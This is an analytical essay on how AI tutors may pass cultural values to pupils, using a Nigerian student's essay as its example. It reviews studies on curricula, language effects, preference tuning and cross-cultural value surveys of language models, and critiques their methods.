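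Some American states came closer to changing only the language when they banned teaching in German after the First World War. Fouka (2020), as summarised by Caminal and colleagues, found that the bans left German Americans more isolated from mainstream culture. Parents seem to have compensated by teaching their children more about being German. The bans were openly hostile, though, and followed a war with Germany. A Nigerian family that wants English lessons for its daughter has much less reason to react this way.

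### Answering in a second language

Language might also affect what a pupil says while she is using it, without permanently changing her beliefs. Psychologists call one version of this idea cultural frame switching. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing* explains that people who have absorbed two cultures hold two sets of learned values and beliefs, and that cues from their surroundings activate one or the other. Language can be such a cue. *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals* describes a study in which Greek-English bilinguals heard the same story in both languages. They felt concern for the main character when they heard it in Greek, and indifference when they heard it in English.

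That was a small interview study, and a story is never quite the same in translation. A much larger study by the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing (2005) had a similar result. She gave students in 24 countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language, and answers from different countries were more alike in English. English may have reminded the students of English-speaking norms, or they may have adjusted their answers to what they thought a foreign researcher wanted. Neither study shows how long such an effect lasts, or how far it extends beyond questionnaires and stories.

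Researchers have done far more to replicate a different finding, the foreign-language effect on moral judgement. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues asked students to imagine standing on a footbridge as a train approached five people. The students could save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the train. In their native language, 18% said they would push him, compared with 44% in a foreign language.

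The researchers tested whether the culture behind each language could explain this. Some of the students were native Spanish speakers with English as a foreign language, and the others were the reverse:

| | Would push, asked in Spanish | Would push, asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

Each group became more willing to push the man when using its foreign language, whichever language that was. If English had brought English-speaking values to mind, both groups should have moved in the same direction when they used it. The researchers suggest that a foreign language dulls the horror of pushing him. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that weaker emotions did not account for the effect, and proposed that people have less access to social and moral norms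 in a foreign language. On either explanation, using English as a foreign language would slightly weaken the influence of a pupil's own norms without giving her new ones.

Later work suggests a smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an average difference of 0.23 SD. The difference was 0.32 SD for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, and there was no reliable effect on judgements of everyday moral stories. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports a meta-analysis that found only a very small effect even for direct harm. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024) note in *Bilinguals on the footbridge* that results for the footbridge dilemma itself vary from study to study.

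Fluency also matters. Costa and colleagues saw a rise of 32 percentage points among students who rated their foreign language below average and 20 points among the rest. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from early childhood. Kemi is probably closer to these students than to someone who started learning Spanish at 12, because she has used English at school for years. Her essay on whether a daughter should leave home is also much more like an everyday moral story than a choice about killing someone. The foreign-language effect is therefore a poor reason to expect her to reach different conclusions in English and Yoruba.

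### Whether English teaching spreads English-speaking values

In *Linguistic Imperialism* (1992), the linguist Robert Phillipson made the best-known case that teaching English also spreads the norms of English-speaking countries. He argued that Britain and the United States promoted English abroad as neutral technical help, although it served their economic and political interests. Former colonies imported experts, teacher training, textbooks and norms along with the language, and so came to depend on English-speaking countries for their idea of good teaching.

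Phillipson traced much of this to a 1961 conference at Makerere in Uganda, which helped to establish five beliefs about teaching English:

- Teachers should use only English in class.
- The ideal teacher is a native speaker.
- Children should start as early as possible.
- They should hear as much English as possible.
- Using other languages lowers the standard of English.

He considered all five beliefs mistaken, and pointed out that they created jobs and sales for English-speaking countries. The results from Cameroon count against the last belief, since three years of lessons in Kom did not harm pupils' English.

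Phillipson's evidence is mainly historical, drawn from policy documents and interviews. It makes a strong case about who benefited from the spread of English and who set the rules. It does not measure what pupils came to believe, and his critics focused on this gap.

Joseph Bisong replied from Nigeria in 1995 that people there learn English for practical reasons and keep their own cultures. He doubted that a few hours of English at school could compete with a mother tongue that children hear all day. This is true of many Nigerian homes, but less true of families who now speak English to their children. Phillipson's supporters can also answer that learning English is less of a free choice when nearly every good job requires it.

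Suresh Canagarajah's *Resisting Linguistic Imperialism in English Teaching* (1999) describes his classroom observations of Tamil university students in Jaffna, in northern Sri Lanka, who were studying from an American textbook during the civil war. They wanted the grammar because they needed it for the exam, and took little interest in the American characters and their conversations. In the margins they drew pictures and wrote about Tamil films, romance and the fight for a separate state.

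Canagarajah cautioned that some of the scribbling may have been boredom, and that the students never doubted they needed English. But they clearly had not absorbed the book's view of life by studying from it. His account covers a single class of adults during a nationalist war, who had more reason than most to resist that view, so it doesn't show how common such resistance is. It does show why analyzing a textbook, or an AI tutor's answers, is not enough to establish what learners take from it. Kemi could object more openly than the students in Jaffna did, by telling the tutor that its example makes no sense in Ibadan.

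### Sesame Street abroad

Educators can also rewrite foreign material before it reaches children. *Sesame Street*, the American television programme for young children, has done this for decades. Besides dubbing American episodes, its makers work with local partners on separate versions called co-productions. Local educators help set the goals, and local writers and performers create new characters and scenes. The American organisation contributes the format and its experience of testing what children learn.

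Some of the new characters convey values openly. The Egyptian version, *Alam Simsim*, has Khokha, a girl who loves learning, because its educators wanted to promote girls' schooling. In 2002, South Africa's *Takalani Sesame* introduced Kami, an HIV-positive puppet, to reduce stigma around the disease.

Mares and Pan (2013) combined 24 studies of these co-productions, covering more than 10,000 children in 15 countries. Children who watched did about 0.29 SD better on average, enough to move a child from the middle of a group to ahead of roughly 61% of it. The outcomes included literacy, numeracy and knowledge of health and safety. The effect on social reasoning and attitudes to other groups was smaller, at about 0.19 SD. Some studies were experiments. Others compared children who watched a lot with children who watched little, and those children's families may have differed in other ways.

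The meta-analysis shows that an imported format can teach children, and to some extent change their attitudes, after local educators have rewritten it. It does not show that the rewriting improved the results. To test that, researchers would have to give some children the local version and others a dubbed American one.

It is also unclear whose values a co-production conveys. The United States government's aid agency paid for *Alam Simsim*, and both the agency and the Egyptian educators made girls' education a priority. The Egyptians knew what they were agreeing to, which is very different from adopting a foreign norm without noticing it. But an Egyptian father who disapproved of Khokha had no more say over her than over a character in a foreign programme.

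### Content, language and materials compared

Of the three channels, explicit content has the strongest evidence. The studies from China, Taiwan and Chile compare people only a year or so apart in age, and in China the language of the lessons stayed the same, so language cannot explain the results there. The evidence for language is much weaker, because reanalysis did not support the main finding from Catalonia, and the effect on moral judgement is small and has little to do with culture. The evidence for adapted materials is somewhere in between.

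This ranking partly reflects what is easy to study. When a ministry replaces a textbook on a known date, researchers can compare pupils who used the old and new versions, but nobody records when word problems began to assume that a girl's earnings are her own. Such details could have a large influence or almost none, and none of these studies would detect it. Researchers can also describe the values in teaching material without knowing how they affect pupils. *Separation of Church and State Curricula?* (Adukia and Harrison, 2026) analysed American textbooks published between 1980 and 2022 and found that those for religious private schools put more emphasis on religious and character values. But parents who choose such schools often hold these values already, so the books may only repeat what children learn at home.

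Most of the causal studies also concern a government teaching its own citizens, whereas an AI tutor usually runs on a model from another country. Imported curricula are common, but researchers have seldom been able to compare the beliefs of similar pupils with and without one. A foreign source might persuade less, because it lacks the authority of the state and fits less well with what pupils hear at home. Pupils might also be less suspicious of it, but many of the students at Peking University changed their views even though they knew the Party had chosen their textbooks.

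The amount of exposure also differs. Chinese pupils studied their books for three years to prepare for an exam that helped decide which university they could attend. Kemi might ask a tutor about her essay for twenty minutes and forget most of the answer, so only experiments with chatbots can show how much such a conversation changes anyone's mind.

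## Where an AI tutor's values come from

A committee wrote China's new politics textbooks, and its head announced what they were meant to do. No committee writes an AI tutor's answers. They result from a series of choices by different people, most of whom were not thinking about lessons:

| Stage | What happens | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text | The developer, from whatever text exists |
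| Example answers | The model learns to imitate good replies | The developer and whoever wrote the replies, sometimes another model |
| Preference tuning | Training moves the model towards answers that raters prefer | The developer and its raters |
| Written rules | The developer sets out how the model should behave and trains it accordingly | The developer |
| System prompt | The model receives standing instructions | A tutoring company, ministry, school or teacher |
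| Lesson material | The model receives a textbook passage, a question or a pupil's work | The school and the pupil |

### How portrayals differ by maker and language

Models from different countries describe the same people differently. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to "tell me about" 3,991 public figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. In a fresh conversation, the same model then read its description and rated how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive. A pupil might well ask a tutor about a public figure, so this design is closer to ordinary use than a survey of a model's opinions.

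American models prompted in English gave more favorable ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave more favorable ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language also had a separate effect. Across all the models, ratings in Russian were more critical of the West, and ratings in Chinese were more favorable to China.

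The maker's country is only a rough guide to a model's values. Google and xAI are both American, but Google's model was more favourable to people associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's to people associated with national sovereignty. The models from Alibaba and Baidu, which are both Chinese, differed in a similar way.

The study appeared in a journal in January 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. It covered no African language and few African figures, so we can infer little from it about what Kemi would read in Yoruba. Buyl and colleagues also did not try to identify why the models differ. A Chinese and an American model could differ because of their training text, their raters or their developers' rules, and separating these causes would require a different kind of study.

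### Pretraining text

Developers choose which text to collect and filter, but they can only choose from what people have written. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it reported that nearly 90% of the pretraining text was in English. Yoruba was not on its list of languages that made up at least 0.005% of the text. Later models have learned from more languages, though many developers no longer publish how much of their text is in each one.

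*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tried to trace moral answers back to their sources using OLMo-2, a model whose training text is public. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and only 2.8% from the later stages that teach a model how to respond. But pretraining supplies nearly all the text a model is trained on, so it would supply most of the matches even if later training had more influence on the answers.

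*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) did not find that models trained on a lot of Arabic or Chinese resembled people who speak those languages, as they should if the language mix determined values. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab survey answers. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had learned from large amounts of Chinese, were clearly on the self-expression side of the World Values Survey map. The paper attributes these results mainly to the test, which consists of ten questions in English. If that is right, the training text may still shape a model's values, but the evidence that it does is weaker, because some of it comes from the same ten questions.

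### Whether models work through English

A model processes text in layers, and researchers can check which word it would produce if it stopped partway. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues did this with Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, they found the English word "flower" in the middle layers before the Chinese word appeared in the last ones.

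In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) steered what models wrote by changing the models' internal states. Steering worked better when the researchers calculated the change from English text, even when the model was writing in another language.

These layers may contain concepts shared across languages more than English itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much of the same internal machinery to process "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, and separate parts to put the answer into the right one. The shared parts connected more directly to English words, however, so English still had a privileged place.

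None of this shows that the model applies English-speaking values. An internal state that resembles the word "flower" does not encode a view about families. There is more reason to worry about ideas that English lacks a word for, such as the Yoruba *ọmọlúàbí*, a person of good character who, among other things, respects elders. A model that treated this as roughly "good person" might leave out the respect for elders, but these studies did not test anything like that.

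The machinery a model shares across languages could also carry values from one language to another. If developers do most of their preference tuning in English, that tuning could affect answers in Yoruba even if no Yoruba speaker ever rated them. But the transfer can't be complete, because Buyl and colleagues found that changing the prompt language changed how models portrayed public figures.

### Example answers

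After pretraining, a model can only continue text, so it might respond to Kemi's question with three more questions. Developers fix this by training it on example requests and replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's values change during this training. They trained models from two families on one of two popular sets of examples, and tested them during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

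People use the datasets WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions. Neither was meant to teach a view on immigration, but training the same small Llama model on each produced different stances. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides, and about 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. The Llama model trained on it became much more neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training on it made the model more supportive.

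A model can pick up opinions from another model's answers to maths problems. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained pairs of models to give the majority survey answers of opposing American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then had these models answer 5,000 maths problems and trained smaller models on the answers. When given the opinion survey, each smaller model leaned more towards its teacher's group than the model trained on the opposing teacher's answers did. This held for every smaller model and every pair of groups. A company might build a cheap maths tutor from a larger model's worked solutions and reasonably assume that they carry no political opinions. However, the experiment used small models with deliberately strong leanings, so a commercial tutor may inherit much less.

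### How preference tuning can enlarge a majority

In preference tuning, raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers hire the raters and tell them what to look for. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to tune an early model this way, and in a small survey of them, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. A rater's nationality may therefore matter less than the instructions, but pooling the choices can distort the result no matter who the raters are.

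Suppose Kemi asks whether the daughter in her essay should leave home. Answer A says that the choice is the daughter's, and answer B says that she should follow her parents' wishes. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer A. A common method gives each answer a score, called a reward, and links the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Setting the left side to 0.8 gives exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = 0.25, so the gap r_A − r_B is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then raises the model's expected reward but charges a penalty for departing from the starting model. The size of the penalty depends on a number called beta. With a high beta the model stays close to where it began, and with a low beta it pursues reward more freely. If training finds the best trade-off, the result is:

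odds of A over B after tuning = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / beta)

If the starting model is indifferent, the starting odds are 1, and the same 80 raters lead to very different tutors:

| Beta | Odds of A over B | How often the tutor gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | almost always |

A fifth of the raters preferred the answer about the parents' wishes, but at a beta of 0.5 only about one pupil in 17 would see it. If the starting model already favoured A by 3 to 1, the odds in A's favour would triple to 48 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, pupils would always see the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

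A real tutor, unlike the one in the example, can choose from countless answers, including one that presents both sides. Raters may also have liked A because it was better written. In practice, the reward scores are estimates, and developers often stop training before it reaches the best trade-off. Xiao and colleagues also propose a different penalty, which rewards variety and in theory reproduces the raters' split. In tests on two older models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

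Preference tuning sometimes hardly changes a model's stances. Bhatia and colleagues found little movement with two widely used sets of ratings, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in values. They then made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With these pairs, one common tuning method moved the model strongly toward the preferred side when that side matched its existing leaning, but only partway when it did not. Another method barely moved the model, apparently because it penalizes departures from the starting model, since weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

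Liu and colleagues tested the effect of majorities directly by varying one group's share of the opinions in the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, every tuning method they tried produced models whose answers were more lopsided than the data. This was true even of training on example answers alone, which uses no ratings, so the Bradley-Terry arithmetic can't be the only cause. On new questions, the models moved towards the majority without exaggerating it. Letting a model reason before answering brought its answers close to the mix of opinions in the training data.

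A second round of training on example answers with an even mix of opinions could remove a model's leaning, but a standard form of preference tuning with the same mix left most of it in place.

### National leanings before and after tuning

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after the later stages of training. Each model read about a dispute between two countries, such as a military plane shot down after entering foreign airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that the details of the story would not favor either country.

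Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before its later training, but afterwards its answers favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. They also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so the preference did not come only from facts about China.

Six of the seven models shifted in the direction you would expect from their maker's country, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. When Qwen had to explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing, its choices split almost evenly.

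The title also overstates what the experiment can show. A model may pick up a national leaning in pretraining that a multiple-choice test can't detect until later training teaches the model to answer such questions. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this and add that they can't tell a deliberate policy from a side effect of training for something else.

Later training also pushes models in different directions on family and custom. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after this training on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Meta's Llama became more likely to put the preference first, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's models became more likely to follow the norm.

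### The developers' written rules

Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Under the constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026, its model Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

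The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models to pursue no agenda of their own, to describe significant views fairly and to help users make their own decisions. On moral questions, a model should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

These rules would stop a tutor from telling Kemi what to think about most political disputes. They are less neutral on her essay, because they call for respecting a person's own decisions, and the essay is about whether the decision belongs to the daughter or the family. A tutor that followed both documents carefully could present the two sides fairly in her draft, then treat the choice as hers alone once she said she was the daughter.

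A developer's rules describe what it wants a model to do, which may differ from what the model does. *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic's study of real conversations, gives some idea of how a model behaves in practice. Huang and colleagues found helpfulness and professionalism most often, each in about 23% of conversations, followed by transparency in 17%. These values fit Anthropic's older aim of a "helpful, harmless, honest" assistant.

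More specific values depended on the request. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, similar to the reply Barkin's Indonesian friend got from ChatGPT. "Filial piety" was one of thousands of values that appeared rarely. Claude supported the user's own values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%, so a pupil's message probably shapes many replies at least as much as the developer's rules do.

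The resemblance between the rules and the results is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude did the labelling, and a model trained to be helpful may over-identify helpfulness. The labels were short English phrases, which could hide differences between cultures. The conversations took place in February 2025, before the current constitution, and the study's design does not show which stage of training produced a given value.

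### The system prompt and the lesson material

Schools and ministries can't retrain a model, but they can write its system prompt. In *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) asked models questions on eight kinds of educational topic and recorded which cultures' perspectives the answers included. They then tried a system prompt that asked for a range of perspectives, and a setup in which several copies of a model each wrote from one culture's viewpoint and another copy combined the results. A score for how evenly the answers covered the cultures was 3.25% with no special instructions and 98% with the several-copy setup. Because each copy was instructed to represent a culture, the 98% mostly shows that models follow instructions, not that people from those cultures would recognise themselves in the answers.

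Asking for more viewpoints seems to work better than asking for less bias. Qwen still favoured China when Bladon and Bent told it to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved", though the odds fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, likewise report that simple instructions had a limited effect on models that favoured one country's account of historical events. Jeripity Venkata used no system prompt in the audit of family and work advice, so a school that also used none would get the individualist leaning found there.

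The last influence is whatever text the school or pupil adds. Liu and colleagues inserted a sentence that attributed the opposing group's answer to a source, much as a textbook passage might. Models that had been neutral throughout training switched on 21% of the questions where they had held the other view, compared with at most 2% for models that had leaned one way throughout. If tutors behave similarly, a local textbook will have the most influence where the model had no strong leaning.

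The language of the material may also matter. Bladon and Bent gave the French company Mistral's model a story in one language and a question in another. A Chinese story with an English question removed nearly all of the model's leaning against China, while an English story with a Chinese question removed only about two-thirds. The exact figures are uncertain because the model often avoided the multiple-choice format in English, and with Qwen the languages of the story and the question both had an effect. Still, the language of the passage Kemi's school supplies may influence her tutor's answer more than the language she types in.

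## How a model's values are measured, and how they change with language

Researchers can only partly predict the values a tutor will express from its training data and its developers' rules, so they study what models write, mostly in one of two ways. Some give a model survey questions that people have already answered and compare the answers, which are easy to score. Others describe a personal dilemma, ask the model for advice and score the reply. Dilemmas are closer to what a pupil might type, but someone has to judge each reply.

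### Survey questions

The World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A researcher can ask a model the same question and compare its answer with the national averages. After a few dozen questions, she can see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

The usual reference point is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Tao and colleagues. They asked five of OpenAI's GPT models to answer ten World Values Survey questions, in English, as an average human being. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt often brought the answers closer to that country's, but sometimes it made no difference or made the match worse. The researchers warned that the results might depend on the use of English and the exact wording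 of the prompts, and that survey answers may not predict what a model does in other settings.

Later studies also found that models' default values resemble those of Europeans, though not always from the same part of Europe. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, models that answered as a "typical person" fell among the Catholic European countries on the WVS map. Their answers also varied far less than those of real people.

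*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that the models' scores stayed close together whichever country the researchers asked about, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. A country whose people also give middling answers will then look well represented, even if the model has learned nothing about it. So it helps to check whether a model's answers change with the country, as well as how close they are to the local average.

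### Ten models in eleven languages

The largest recent study to test this, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026), put 63 survey questions to ten American, French and Chinese models in eleven languages. Thirty-nine of the questions came from the WVS and 24 from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that grew out of research on the employees of a large international company. The study paired each language with one country, such as Hindi with India, and native speakers checked the translations.

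For the preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), researchers asked each question in four ways and repeated it twelve times, producing 332,640 answers. One version, which only asked the question in the local language, did not work well because the models switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The researchers dropped this version from the main analysis and kept the three that told the model to answer as a human or as a person of a given nationality.

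For each question, they then checked whether the models' answers rose and fell from country to country in the same way as people's answers do. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in this respect, and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Prompt | Correlation on WVS questions | Correlation on Values Survey Module dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
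| English, nationality named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming a nationality brought the answers closer to what people in that country believe than changing the language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but mostly not toward local beliefs. A pupil who switched languages to get a more local answer would often get a different answer that was no more local.

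The researchers also compared the models' whole pattern of answers with each country's. When they asked in Hindi for the answers of "a human", the pattern correlated 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.70 with Americans'. When they asked in Hindi for the answers of an Indian person, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.68. Changing the prompt made more difference for Egypt. Answers in Arabic correlated 0.26 with Egyptians' and 0.69 with Germans', but when the prompt was in English and named the nationality, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.39.

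Across all the languages, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany (0.75), the United States (0.73), the Netherlands (0.71) and Japan (0.68). Brazil came next at 0.35, and India was last at 0.10. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern to the American ones. All ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, especially social tolerance. The countries' populations were more divided on homosexuality than on any other question in the comparison, yet the models rated it highly justifiable in nearly every language.

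In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that models often have local cultural knowledge but default to English-centred answers, even when writing in another language. Stating the cultural context brings out much more of that knowledge. A question in Yoruba may therefore be a weaker cue than the words "I am from Nigeria", which could explain the stronger effect of nationality.

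But the stronger cue can also produce a caricature. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to describe an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

Some of the differences between languages may come from the survey's wording rather than the models. The official English questionnaire asks about "having casual sex", while the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. The study also included no country or language from sub-Saharan Africa, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier. The study therefore supports a general expectation about what Kemi's tutor would do in Yoruba, but not a numerical estimate.

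### Advice on dilemmas

Few pupils will ask a tutor to rate divorce from 1 to 10, so Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which is close to Kemi's essay, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but the parents are ageing and struggling, the younger siblings can't manage alone, and the wider family says the eldest has a duty to stay.

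Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and compared four kinds of prompt:

| Language | Country label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 4.23 |
| Local | None | 3.94 |
| Local | "I am from India", for example | 3.74 |
| English | "I am from India", for example | 3.71 |

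The last two rows differ only in language and the first and last only in the label, so comparing each pair isolates the effect of that one change. The first kind of prompt ran once, for the United States, and the other three ran for each of the nine remaining countries. That makes 28 sets of ten dilemmas for each of the three models, or 840 replies in total.

To compare the advice with local opinion, Jeripity Venkata gave each country a survey score for each dilemma, also from 1 to 5, based on a WVS question. The misalignment score is the difference between the two:

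misalignment = score of the advice − survey score of the country

In the study's example, a model advises an Indian woman whose husband wants her to leave her job. The advice scores 3.9, and India's survey score is 2.08. The misalignment is 3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82, so the advice counts as much more individualist than local opinion.

The average gap between the models' advice and the surveys was +0.76 across all 840 replies, where a positive number means the advice was more individualist. The gap was almost the same for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89), and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap of any country (+1.85), and Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey (−0.43). The topic with the largest gap was a woman's career after marriage (+1.85), followed closely by arranged marriage. Whether to challenge a manager at work was the only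 topic on which the models were clearly more deferential than the surveys, and the difference was slight.

With the country label held constant, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable change. If this holds, the effect of language on a tutor's advice depends on the model, so no general rule can predict it.

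However, these effects are tiny on a five-point scale. The p-values are 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini. A common correction for testing three models lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which makes Claude's result borderline and Gemini's non-significant.

The averages also obscure a large difference between Hindi and the other languages. Without a country label, replies in Hindi scored 3.15, while replies in Chinese, Russian, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German and Japanese all scored between 3.90 and 4.10, not far below the English baseline of 4.23. Naming India in an English prompt had about the same effect as using Hindi (3.05), so Hindi seems to work as a cue for India in a way that Spanish does not for Mexico. This may be partly because Spanish is spoken in many countries, but Japanese is spoken mainly in one, and replies in Japanese also scored close to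 the English baseline.

Nigeria's prompts were all in English, so they test the effect of the label but not of Yoruba. Replies scored 4.17 without the label and about 3.8 with it. If Kemi told a tutor where she lived, she would probably get slightly more family-minded advice that still favoured her own choice.

### Problems with the size of the gap

The most serious problem with this study is the survey score. Jeripity Venkata gives the code of each WVS question behind it, and four of the five codes belong to questions on other subjects in the World Values Survey's own questionnaire:

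| Code | Subject according to the study | Subject in the WVS questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

IHSN's survey catalogue also lists Q45 as respect for authority, and the question about divorce is Q185. The codes could be errors in the write-up, but judging by the scores, the wrong questions seem to have gone into the calculation. Germany scores 2.35 on "divorce" and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly less accepting of divorce than Indians, and that is very hard to believe.

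Even the intended questions would have been loose substitutes. Attitudes to divorce are a poor guide to views on arranged marriage, since someone can accept both or reject both. Knowing how important religion is to people also helps little in predicting whether they think someone with severe anxiety should see a therapist.

The scale is also a problem. Several countries have survey scores of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which Jeripity Venkata explains as national averages at the end of the answer scale. That would require everyone interviewed in the country to have given the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the scores so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. A 5 would then mean "the most individualist country on this question", while a 5 from the AI judges means "strongly individualist advice", so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning.

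The worked example contains a smaller mistake. It uses 2.08 for India, which is the country's average over all five questions. The study's table gives 1.00 for the question that corresponds to the woman's career, so by the study's method the misalignment should be 3.9 − 1.00 = +2.90.

The judging has weaknesses too. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation (0.575² ≈ 0.33). Both judges are language models and may share the biases of the models they judged, and no human rater checked their scores. Their instructions also stated the person's home country, which could have influenced the scores.

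The Nigerian replies offer a rough check on this last point. Nigeria's unlabeled prompts were the same English text as the American baseline, and the two sets of replies scored 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country apparently made little difference to the judges there. This also makes it less worrying that the baseline ran only for the United States, though it has only thirty replies.

The details in the dilemmas favour personal choice. The student who wants to leave a degree feels "suffocated every day", and a doctor has recommended that the person with anxiety see a therapist. Someone who puts family first in every survey might still advise that person to see the therapist. Nobody asked people in the ten countries what advice they would give, which would have been a much fairer comparison than their answers to general questions.

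Jeripity Venkata, who worked alone, acknowledges that the study used few dilemmas, relied on Google Translate and had no human raters. The data and code are public, so someone could redo the calculation with the right questions.

Correcting the survey scores would not change the scores for the advice, which were on the individualist side for every country, though only just for India. One judge rated the advice's support for personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5 on average, with little difference between dilemmas. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that these models tend to favour personal choice, and that a country label changes their advice more than the language does. The gap between the advice and Nigerian opinion may well be large, but +1.85 is not a reliable measure of it.

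### Why Japan looks both close and far away

The two studies seem to disagree about Japan. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that it was one of the four countries whose values the models matched best. Jeripity Venkata found that it was the only country the models treated as more collectivist than it is, and attributed this to old stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded society.

Both results can be true because they come from different measures. A correlation shows whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, regardless of how far apart they are. If people in a country answer three questions with 1, 5 and 9 and a model answers 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1, even though the model is three points off on two of the questions. The misalignment score compares the answers themselves, so it would count those gaps. The studies also used different questions. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's comparison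 included many about sex, abortion and other moral issues, on which Japanese answers resemble those of Germans and Americans.

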